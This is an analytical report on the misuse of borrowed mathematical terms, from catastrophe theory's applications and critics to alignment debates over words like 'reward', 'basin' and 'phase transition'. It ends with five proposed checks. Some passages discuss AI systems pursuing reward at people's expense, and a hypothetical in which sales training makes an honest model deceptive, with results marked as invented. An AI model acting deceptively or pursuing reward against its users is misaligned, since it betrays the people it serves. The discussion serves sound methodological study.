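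dx/dt = a + bx − x³.

The state x changes quickly, while a and b, the control parameters, change slowly. When b is zero or negative, there is one resting state for each value of a, and x follows a smoothly. When b is positive, there are two stable resting states, with an unstable one between them, as long as 27a² is less than 4b³. One of the stable states disappears where

27a² = 4b³.

At b = 3 this gives a² = 4, so the jumps come at a = 2 and a = −2. Suppose the system starts in the lower state and a slowly rises. At a = 0, x is about −1.73, and by a = 2 it has risen to −1. There the lower state merges with the unstable one and vanishes, so x jumps to 2. If a then falls, x stays in the upper state until a = −2, where it drops from 1 to −2. The jump point depends on whether a is rising or falling, which is called hysteresis.

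The two jump lines meet at a = b = 0 in a sharp point called the cusp. The landscape there is x⁴/4, which has a degenerate minimum. Neural networks have minima of this kind too, and some recent papers on learning theory cite Thom.

Thom's theorem covers systems that always move downhill on some landscape and have at most four control parameters. Their sudden changes can typically take only seven basic forms, and with two parameters the only forms are the cusp and the simpler fold, in which one stable state disappears. A small error in the equation will move or bend the cusp but won't remove it. However, the theorem describes the landscape only near the special point, and only up to a smooth change of coordinates.

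### Angry dogs

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman did most to publicize the theory. In "Catastrophe Theory", a 1976 article for *Scientific American*, he applied the cusp to a dog that is both angry and afraid. The two control parameters are rage and fear, and the state is the dog's behaviour, on a scale from flight to attack. An angry dog that grows steadily more afraid should keep attacking for a while, then suddenly flee. A frightened dog that grows steadily angrier should suddenly attack, but at a different combination of rage and fear.

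Zeeman proposed measuring a dog's rage by its open mouth or bared teeth and its fear by its flattened ears, signs he took from the animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz. But the article contains no measurements of any dog. Zeeman assumed that behaviour forms a smooth scale from retreat through growling to attack, and that the dog's brain keeps it in the most likely behaviour until that behaviour is no longer possible. He called the result a "phenomenological model only", one that could not yet explain the behaviour.

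Even if the cusp is the right shape, the prediction that the dog will flee depends on scales that nobody had measured. Suppose a is rage minus fear and b is rage plus fear. A dog with a rage of 3 and no fear attacks, and adding fear never makes it flee, because the region with two stable states widens too fast for the dog to leave it. If a is instead ten times rage minus fear, the dog flees when its fear reaches about 3.7. Thom's theorem treats both cases as the same cusp.

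Hysteresis is a further assumption. If random disturbances let a system reach the deeper of two valleys, then in the example with b = 3 it will switch at a = 0 in both directions. Zeeman noted that this normally happens when liquids boil and vapours condense. Rewriting the standard equation for gases as a cusp gives two separate thresholds, but a substance ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature and pressure.

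Near the end of the article, Zeeman claimed much more broadly that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe." This doesn't follow from the theorem. The locked spins in the earlier model of a magnet respond abruptly to a changing field, but they follow a smooth, steep curve with no second stable state. Other systems jump from rest into a large, repeating oscillation. A system that always moves downhill can't do this, because it can never return to its starting height. Zeeman himself said that the brain has cyclic attractors and that mathematicians did not yet know the rules for jumps between them.

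### Riots at Gartree

Unlike the dog model, Zeeman's model of prison riots used data. He and several co-authors set out the approach in *A model for prison disturbances* (1975), and he applied it to events at Gartree Prison in England in 1972. Of the sources used here, *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, a 2003 discussion paper by the economist J. Barkley Rosser that became a journal article in 2007, gives the fullest account. The control parameters were "alienation", measured by punishments plus segregation, and "tension", measured by sickness plus applications to the governor plus welfare visits. Zeeman interpreted the scattered data points as showing two cusps.

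The records were real, but their link to the model was an assumption. A prisoner might report sick because of tension or because of influenza. Adding the counts gives a welfare visit the same weight as a day's sickness, and different weights would move the points relative to one another. A cusp is also easy to fit. If a and b can each be any constant plus any weighted sum of the two measures, there are six numbers to choose for one cusp and twelve for two. A convincing test would have used one period to fix these numbers and then predicted the disturbances in another. Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory in general, thinks most of the criticism of this study was valid.

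### The attack and the replies

By then the publicity had become extravagant. In a 1978 review quoted in *Erik Christopher Zeeman*, the mathematician Stephen Smale mentions an announcement for one of Zeeman's lectures that called the theory the most important development in mathematics since calculus. The back cover of Thom's book carried a newspaper's comparison to Newton's *Principia*.

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked applications of catastrophe theory in *Nature* in 1977. The following year, in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, they examined a model of war by Zeeman and Carlos Isnard. In Zeeman's version, threat and cost are the control parameters, and a nation under growing threat makes concessions until it suddenly declares war. Sussmann and Zahler objected that such models are presented as explanations of behaviour but only restate that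 it is discontinuous.

According to Rosser, the critics' main charges were that most applications were only qualitative, that many of the quantitative ones used spurious numbers, and that the mathematics required conditions the subjects didn't meet. The most serious of these conditions is that the system must always move downhill on a landscape. A system with one variable always has such a landscape, but a system with several often doesn't. Another condition is that time can't be a control parameter, although many applications used it as one. Thom answered that one could embed a catastrophe in a larger system that included time, but Rosser notes that it is very hard to tell whether a real system allows this.

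The critics also made mistakes. In *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, Poston (1978) reports that letters to *Nature* pointed out many errors and misquotations in Zahler and Sussmann's article. He adds that the two had criticized a paper on denaturation without knowing of two sequels that had already answered their valid objections. The physicist Michael Berry also replied in *Nature*, with *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). According to Zeeman, Berry had used the theory to predict new results about light and fluid flow and then confirmed them by experiment.

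Zahler and Sussmann's attack on Zeeman's model of stock markets has aged badly. In that model, some traders buy shares they think are cheap, while others follow trends, and a market with too many trend-followers can crash. Zahler and Sussmann called it unscientific because the trend-followers did not have "rational expectations", meaning they did not make the best forecasts the evidence allowed. Many economists would have agreed in 1977. Then US share prices fell 22% in one day in October 1987, and models that mix different kinds of traders have since become common. Rosser says papers on such models increasingly cite Zeeman's.

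Thom eventually agreed with the critics about the theory's practical usefulness, writing in 1983 that their main complaint was "in essence well founded". He still defended the theory as a way of understanding reality and classifying similar situations. Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, also grants that its practical results are limited and asks readers to value its philosophical implications as well. This defence is consistent, but it gives up the hope of predicting sudden changes, which had made the theory exciting to social scientists.

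### What lasted, and what the backlash cost

Bernard Malgrange and John Mather had proved Thom's theorem in the 1960s, but its applications failed where nobody could show that a brain, a prison or a government met the theorem's conditions. The applications worked best where researchers already had an equation or a physical law. A beam that buckles under a load moves to a state of lower energy, so engineers know the energy landscape and can measure the forces that change it. The bright curves that sunlight makes in a cup of coffee also have a known mathematical description. Even Zahler and Sussmann accepted that the theory could have uses in physics and engineering.

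Some uses in ecology and economics lasted too. In 1986 the ecologist Carl Walters used a fold to model trout in the Great Lakes, where heavy fishing can make the population collapse suddenly. He used the model to study how to keep catches high without causing a collapse. Rosser thinks that most of the economic applications he lists were reasonable and that several models of regional trade met all the mathematical conditions. But the economist Yves Balasko, who had used the theory himself, concluded that economic systems rarely meet its conditions. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* gives economists a step-by-step procedure for using the theory. According to the abstract, this procedure brings out the theory's "limited relevance".

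Rosser argues that the reaction against catastrophe theory nevertheless went too far. He reports that by 2003 hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned the theory for a decade, and that no ambitious young economist would dare use the name except in ridicule or a remote footnote. Statistical methods for testing cusp models had existed since 1978, but economists used them surprisingly little. After the 1987 crash, many economists turned to chaos theory, then fashionable, and almost nobody tried Zeeman's model, which Rosser thinks was much better suited to explaining a crash.

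The harm is hard to measure, because economists went on building models with several resting states and sudden jumps under other names. Rosser's best example is a 2003 paper by Florian Wagener that never mentions catastrophe theory. It studies pollution in a lake, which can have more than one long-run outcome. Wagener asked when a threshold separates starting conditions that lead to different outcomes, and found that a type of cusp described in Thom's book guarantees one.

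## Proposed rules for using borrowed terms

Twenty years after Shannon's editorial, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that researchers named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, after what they hoped those parts would do. He advised them to call the main loop of such a program G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. A researcher who theorized that understanding consists of finding intersections in a network could also call the loop NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, which describes what it does. Turner quotes McDermott's warning at length in *Dreams of AI alignment*.

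The test works well for programs because renaming a loop doesn't change what the program does. If the program seems to understand less after the renaming, the difference came only from the old name.

McDermott thought wishful names had misled people. The General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s, turned out to be good mainly for puzzles, and he suggested that the name "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less excitement. He also criticized the name CONTEXTS for the multiple databases in Conniver, a programming language he had helped design, because it implied that understanding a sentence in context would be easy.

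Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made similar complaints in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They criticized "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meanings imply claims that the paper doesn't defend, such as "curiosity" for a rule that rewards a program for reaching states it predicts badly. They also criticized giving new meanings to existing technical terms. "Deconvolution" originally meant undoing a convolution, a standard operation in signal processing, but deep learning researchers also use it for an operation that doesn't undo one. Work on loss landscapes similarly reuses "basin", which already had a technical meaning.

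A third complaint was "mathiness", the use of mathematics more to impress readers than to clarify. One example was the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm. The paper is mainly about training neural networks, which is not a convex problem, but its convergence theorem is about convex problems, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. Other researchers later found a mistake in the proof. Even a correct proof would have been about a different kind of problem, and a reader who saw only that the paper contained a convergence theorem could easily have missed this.

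*Dreams of AI alignment* extends McDermott's warning from programs to theories. The terms it lists include "optimization pressure", "reward", "agent", "power-seeking" and even "training" and "learning". Turner accepts that some of these terms are useful and needed for communication, but he recommends more neutral descriptions, at least in private thought. For example, one might think "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations" instead of "optimal".

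In a reply to a commenter, Turner estimated that he had probably lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games". It's unclear how much of that loss was due to the word "reward", since he might have held the same mistaken theory of what training produces if reward had been called something else.

### Criticizing words or arguments

Several commenters agreed with Turner that the terms were suggestive but disagreed about what follows from that. One was confident that they could use "expectation" to mean a weighted average over a probability distribution without implying that anything inside a computer was anticipating anything. This commenter didn't want to add a caveat every time, and worried about having to watch every word in conversations with Turner. They preferred to criticize arguments instead of language. If someone uses a bad term to reach a false conclusion, they argued, a critic should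 be able to spell out what the term means and point to the step that fails.

Turner replied that he generally criticized terminology only when he saw a mistake in reasoning. He said he had repeatedly noticed a doubtful word, talked to the person who used it, and found errors that matched the word's misleading associations. His experience is some evidence that the words and the errors go together, but it doesn't show which causes which. People who are confused about training might choose confusing words, and a listener who already distrusts a word may be quicker to find an error.

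Another commenter thought that listing many careless uses of a term could discredit people who use it carefully, and argued that a field's success depends much more on its best work than on its average. That is a fair answer to anyone who rejects a whole field because beginners misuse its vocabulary. But Turner's own case suggests that strong researchers misuse terms too, since his power-seeking theorems are correct and appeared at a leading conference.

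mesaoptimizer, the commenter who had admitted to confusing optimization pressure with gradient updates, no longer endorses the term behind that username. (A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.) mesaoptimizer was unsure how confused senior researchers were, but worried that if they did make such mistakes, other people would defer to them and the mistakes would spread.

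In the most useful exchange, the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded to Turner's claim that much of the case for AI accidents depends on word games. Greenblatt said that the use of misleading terms is only weak evidence that the case depends on them. They discussed a report in which Ajeya Cotra argues that systems trained with rewards might come to pursue reward, or something correlated with it, at people's expense. Greenblatt said the argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought that without the word "reward" it would be harder to justify singling out those particular long-term goals.

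Replacing "reward" made their disagreement clearer but didn't settle it. Without that word, anyone making the argument has to give another reason to expect a system to pursue whatever caused its reinforcement. Whether a system would do so is a question about training that experiments can help answer.

Turner made a similar distinction when another commenter defended the study of "goal-directed optimizers". He accepted that people will eventually have AI systems that act on their own to complete tasks, but rejected the stronger claim that these systems will have the internal structure that classic alignment theory describes. Since the same phrase can cover both claims, a writer can defend the weak one and then draw conclusions from the strong one. Once Turner had separated them, the commenter gave reasons for the strong claim, including competitive pressure to build such systems and people's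 wish to hand their planning over to machines.

### Stated and hidden analogies

A similar dispute concerns analogies in general. People who warn about AI have compared it to an alien species, an engineered virus and a baby chimpanzee that might tear off its owner's face as an adult. One critic asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Either comparison can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. To estimate its likelihood, one would have to collect all the relevant cases, including those that don't support the conclusion, and count how often things went wrong.

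The critic wanted people to rely on detailed arguments instead, and offered a contrasting picture in which AI systems are born into human society, shaped to fill human roles, and befriended by millions of people. An opponent pointed out that this picture makes readers think of children, and thought a hidden analogy was worse than a stated one. When someone says openly that AI is like a chimpanzee, readers can immediately ask where the comparison fails. If technical-sounding language hides the comparison, readers may mistake it for a technical argument, and anyone who disagrees has to answer it at length in the same language. The critic replied that the picture was deliberately evocative and was never meant as an argument.

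A borrowed mathematical term can make a comparison sound like a result. "Corrigibility is an attractor" does this when the writer means only that corrigibility is like a valley that a ball rolls into. In that case, it is more honest to write out the comparison.

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak recommends limiting a comparison to one aspect of AI, or to certain systems used in a certain way. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, for example, called language models "stochastic parrots". Barak accepts that this is literally true of the training objective, which rewards a model for reproducing the probabilities of words in its training data. But the comparison is a poor guide to what the models can do. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights did only slightly better on the training objective than a version with 13 billion. Its loss was 1.73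 instead of 1.97, which corresponds roughly to giving the next token a probability of 17.7% instead of 14%. Yet its accuracy on three-digit subtraction was 94.2%, against 9.2% for the smaller model.

Barak also makes fun of "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction and another word on Turner's list. He writes that because nobody knows what a shoggoth is, everyone can agree that AI is one and keep their existing beliefs.

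### Words that come before definitions

The philosopher Richard Boyd gave the best-known defence of using scientific metaphors before anyone can define them. In *Metaphor and Theory Change* (1979), he distinguished metaphors used to teach a finished theory from those used to help build one. Comparing an atom to a tiny solar system mostly helps with teaching, since physicists can state the theory without it. But when psychologists began to describe thought as information processing, they had no way to state the same theory literally. They used the metaphor to work out what to look for, such as how memories are stored and retrieved, and expected to find out later exactly how minds resemble computers.

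Boyd argued that a word can refer to something real before anyone knows what that thing is. People talked about water long before they knew its chemical composition, and a definition written then might have been wrong. On this view, demanding a definition at the start would often stop the research that could produce one.

The word "computer" shows how borrowing a term can go well. Since the 1700s it had meant a person who does calculations. In 1936 Alan Turing imagined such a person writing symbols in the squares of a child's arithmetic book, and supposed that each step depended only on the symbols the person could see and the person's "state of mind". Barak cites this as an example of a valuable metaphor. Turing then replaced the squares with a tape and the state of mind with one of a finite list of states, which gave him a mathematical object. With it he could prove that no such machine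 can solve certain problems, which nobody could have shown from the image of a person with a notebook alone.

Boyd's defence works only if there is something for the word to refer to. One commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* compared research on "goal-directed optimizers" to marking a dragon on a blank map while admitting that one has never seen a dragon and doesn't know exactly what one is. Thinking harder about dragons won't show whether there is one at that spot. Another commenter objected that AI agents already pursue goals in the ordinary sense of the word, if sometimes stupidly. The dragon comparison therefore doesn't fit the everyday notion of a goal, though it may fit a more specific theory about what goes on inside the system. Researchers have to decide how much work to invest in a term before they know whether it refers to anything.

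Defining a word too early can also cause problems, as the alignment researcher Adam Shimi argued in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021). "Deconfusion" is alignment researchers' name for making a vague idea clear enough to reason about. A formula meant to do this may capture only the part of the idea that was easy to write down, and people may then study the formula and forget the original question.

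Two cases from earlier sections fit this warning. Harms's formula for corrigibility turned out to reward nearly the opposite of what he wanted, and Turner came to think his theorems about power were practically irrelevant to alignment. The formulas still had one advantage over the informal ideas, since Harms could work out what his implied and find the flaw himself.

### Known likenesses and open questions

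In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed sorting the properties of the familiar thing in an analogy into those known to carry over, those known not to, and those nobody has checked. Her example was the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, but only billiard balls have colours. The unchecked properties are the useful ones, because each suggests a prediction about gases that might be true.

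Attractors in conversations between chatbots can be sorted the same way. Conversations with different openings often end in similar language, just as trajectories that start at different points in one basin end at the same attractor. One known difference is that a conversation's transcript keeps growing. It is still unknown whether a settled conversation would return to its pattern after an interruption, and anyone who calls the pattern an attractor is predicting that it would.

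An analogy can still be useful if a prediction of this kind fails. Barak thinks human learning is a better comparison for deep learning than traditional statistics is. If neural networks learn like schoolchildren, they should learn much better when they start with easy examples and move on to hard ones. In 2023 he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of this. He kept the comparison but did not assume that every intuition about human learning would apply to neural networks.

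In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that a good analogy carries over relations between things, not the properties of the things themselves. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they ignore the sun's heat and color. They keep relations, such as that the heavier central body attracts the lighter ones and that these revolve around it. People also prefer relations that are connected to one another. The attraction helps explain the revolving, so the two carry over together. The sun is also hotter than the planets, but people leave out that relation because it doesn't help explain the orbits.

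Gentner's point helps separate the uses of "phase transition" described earlier. Cooling a magnet changes the balance between low energy and the number of available configurations. This changes which state has the lowest free energy, and that changes the magnetization. Chen and colleagues found the same chain of relations in the toy model of superposition, with added examples in place of cooling and the shape the network represents in place of the magnetization. When a benchmark score rises steeply with model size, the steep curve is usually the only similarity to the magnet.

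An analogy can still be false even if its relations match. Zeeman's model of an angry dog carried over a full set of connected relations from the cusp, but nobody had tested it with measurements of dogs. Gentner's theory mainly explains how people understand analogies, so we still need experiments to answer Hesse's open questions.

### Five checks

These arguments and the episodes in earlier sections suggest five things to do before relying on a borrowed mathematical term:

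1. Name the possible states of the system and the rule that changes them.
2. Name the measure, and explain how someone would take it.
3. When citing other people's work, say which meaning of the word they use.
4. State what observation would show that the word doesn't apply.
5. Replace the word with a plain description and see whether the argument survives.

A hypothetical author writes, "Honesty training puts a model in a broad basin of attraction, where it stays until optimization pressure triggers a phase transition to deception." The author concludes that developers can safely train an honest model to pursue commercial goals, as long as the pressure stays low.

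**States and rule.** The states could be settings of the model's weights. But the sentence involves two rules for changing them: honesty training and whatever applies the pressure, such as training that rewards the model for making sales. The basin is defined by honesty training. If sales training replaces it, the updates that returned the model to honesty stop, and there may no longer be a basin for the model to stay in. This is easy to miss because "it stays there" sounds like a property of the model alone.

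This check can take the most work, and for some ideas nobody can pass it yet. In 2017, Christiano couldn't have named coordinates for the space of possible minds, and a journal that insisted on them would have rejected an idea that later led to a research agenda. Shimi's warning also applies, because an author who has to name a state space may pick a convenient one. "Nobody knows yet" should therefore be an acceptable answer, provided the author doesn't use results that depend on knowing the state space.

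Each term should be defined by something measurable. "Broad" could mean the share of copies of the model that become honest again after a specified disturbance. "Pressure" could mean the number of steps of sales training. "Deception" is harder to measure. The share of false answers to a fixed set of questions is easy to calculate, but it includes honest mistakes and leaves out true statements chosen to mislead.

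The main objection to this check is that researchers may measure something easier than what they care about, such as false answers instead of deception. A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* gave the example of the old debate about whether advanced AI systems will be tools or agents. One could ask instead whether developers trained a system by reinforcement learning, which has a clear answer but isn't what people wanted to know. Researchers can address this by reporting the measure under its own name and arguing separately that it tracks deception. Measuring also costs money, because estimating what share of copies would recover requires more than one trained model.

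An author who cites a paper that uses a borrowed term should say what the term means in that paper. Suppose the author cites Chen and colleagues as evidence that training can cause phase transitions. Their strongest result is about a Bayesian learner that receives more examples, so it doesn't show what happens as sales training continues. One clause would be enough to say so, as Murfet's distinction between Bayesian and dynamical transitions shows. Pollanen needed only a short disclaimer to say he was making no thermodynamic claim.

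This check only needs to apply to terms that have two meanings in use that lead to different predictions. If it applied to every technical word, the commenter who didn't want to explain "expectation" every time would have a reasonable objection. "Expectation" is rarely ambiguous in this way in a technical paper, but "basin" often is, because a wide region of low error may or may not have a wide set of starting points that lead to it. Another commenter noted that even "maximize" can mean either setting a quantity to its highest possible value or just trying to make it larger.

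"Broad basin" would be wrong if most copies failed to become honest again after the disturbance. "Phase transition" would be wrong if false answers increased by about the same amount with every hundred steps of sales training, because the change wouldn't be sudden. Even a sudden change wouldn't be enough to justify the term, since S-shaped curves have many causes. The author has to drop "phase transition" because there is no control parameter, no free energy and no test of whether the change sharpens as models grow.

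Someone who shares Boyd's view could object that researchers shouldn't have to state in advance what would end a young research programme. An early experiment might fail because the apparatus was poor or because researchers tested the wrong version of the idea. The check can allow for this by applying only to one use of a word in one argument. A failed test would then show that this model's honesty has no broad basin under this kind of training, but leave open whether attractors are a useful idea elsewhere. Without a stated condition for failure, the word would fit any result, as "shoggoth" does.

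**Replacement.** With plain descriptions and invented results, the sentence might become:

"We trained 100 copies of a model to answer 500 product questions truthfully, then fine-tuned each copy on a different set of false answers. In 92 copies, the rate of false answers fell back below 2% within 500 steps of further truthfulness training. When we rewarded the truthful copies for sales instead, their rate of false answers stayed below 2% for 1,000 steps but was above 40% by step 1,200."

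The author's conclusion no longer follows. The copies recovered while truthfulness training was pulling them back, so their recovery doesn't show how they would behave under sales training alone. The last result supports the narrower conclusion that this much sales training was safe for these copies by this measure. It also suggests testing often, because a developer who tested every 500 steps would see a good result at step 1,000 and a very bad one at step 1,500, and would miss the change in between.

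The new version is nearly three times as long as the old one, and an essay written entirely this way would be hard to read. The style would also be hard to follow in conversation. A commenter on Turner's essay described keeping two meanings in mind whenever someone uses a loose term, the one the speaker probably intends and the one the commenter would have meant. The commenter then objects if the argument fails under either meaning. This takes so much working memory that the commenter can't do it when tired and, in practice, follows arguments badly. The commenter thought asking for a concrete example would probably be a better fallback.

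Others prefer examples, because long phrases can be harder to reason with than the words they replace. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote that when mathematicians described a theorem to him, he would imagine an object and change it as they added conditions. If the theorem didn't hold for the final object, he told them it was false. But examples can also mislead, because a reader may mistake an accidental detail for the general point, or the example may contain other suggestive terms, as when an AI system "wants" to make shoes.

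Replacing a borrowed term also requires judgement. Greenblatt and Turner tried it on the same argument about reward and disagreed about whether the argument still held. McDermott could have checked his renamed program by running it, but a computer can't check a reworded argument in prose that way.

### Existing guidance

Conference rules cover parts of this list. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to state in a checklist whether the claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflected the paper's contributions and scope, and whether each theoretical result came with its full assumptions and a proof. An author who called a steep curve a phase transition could answer both questions honestly, because the checklist had no question about what borrowed terms meant. Reviewers could still object, but they would have to notice the problem themselves.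 Much of the debate described in this report took place in forum posts and essays, which had no such checklist and were reviewed mostly by commenters.
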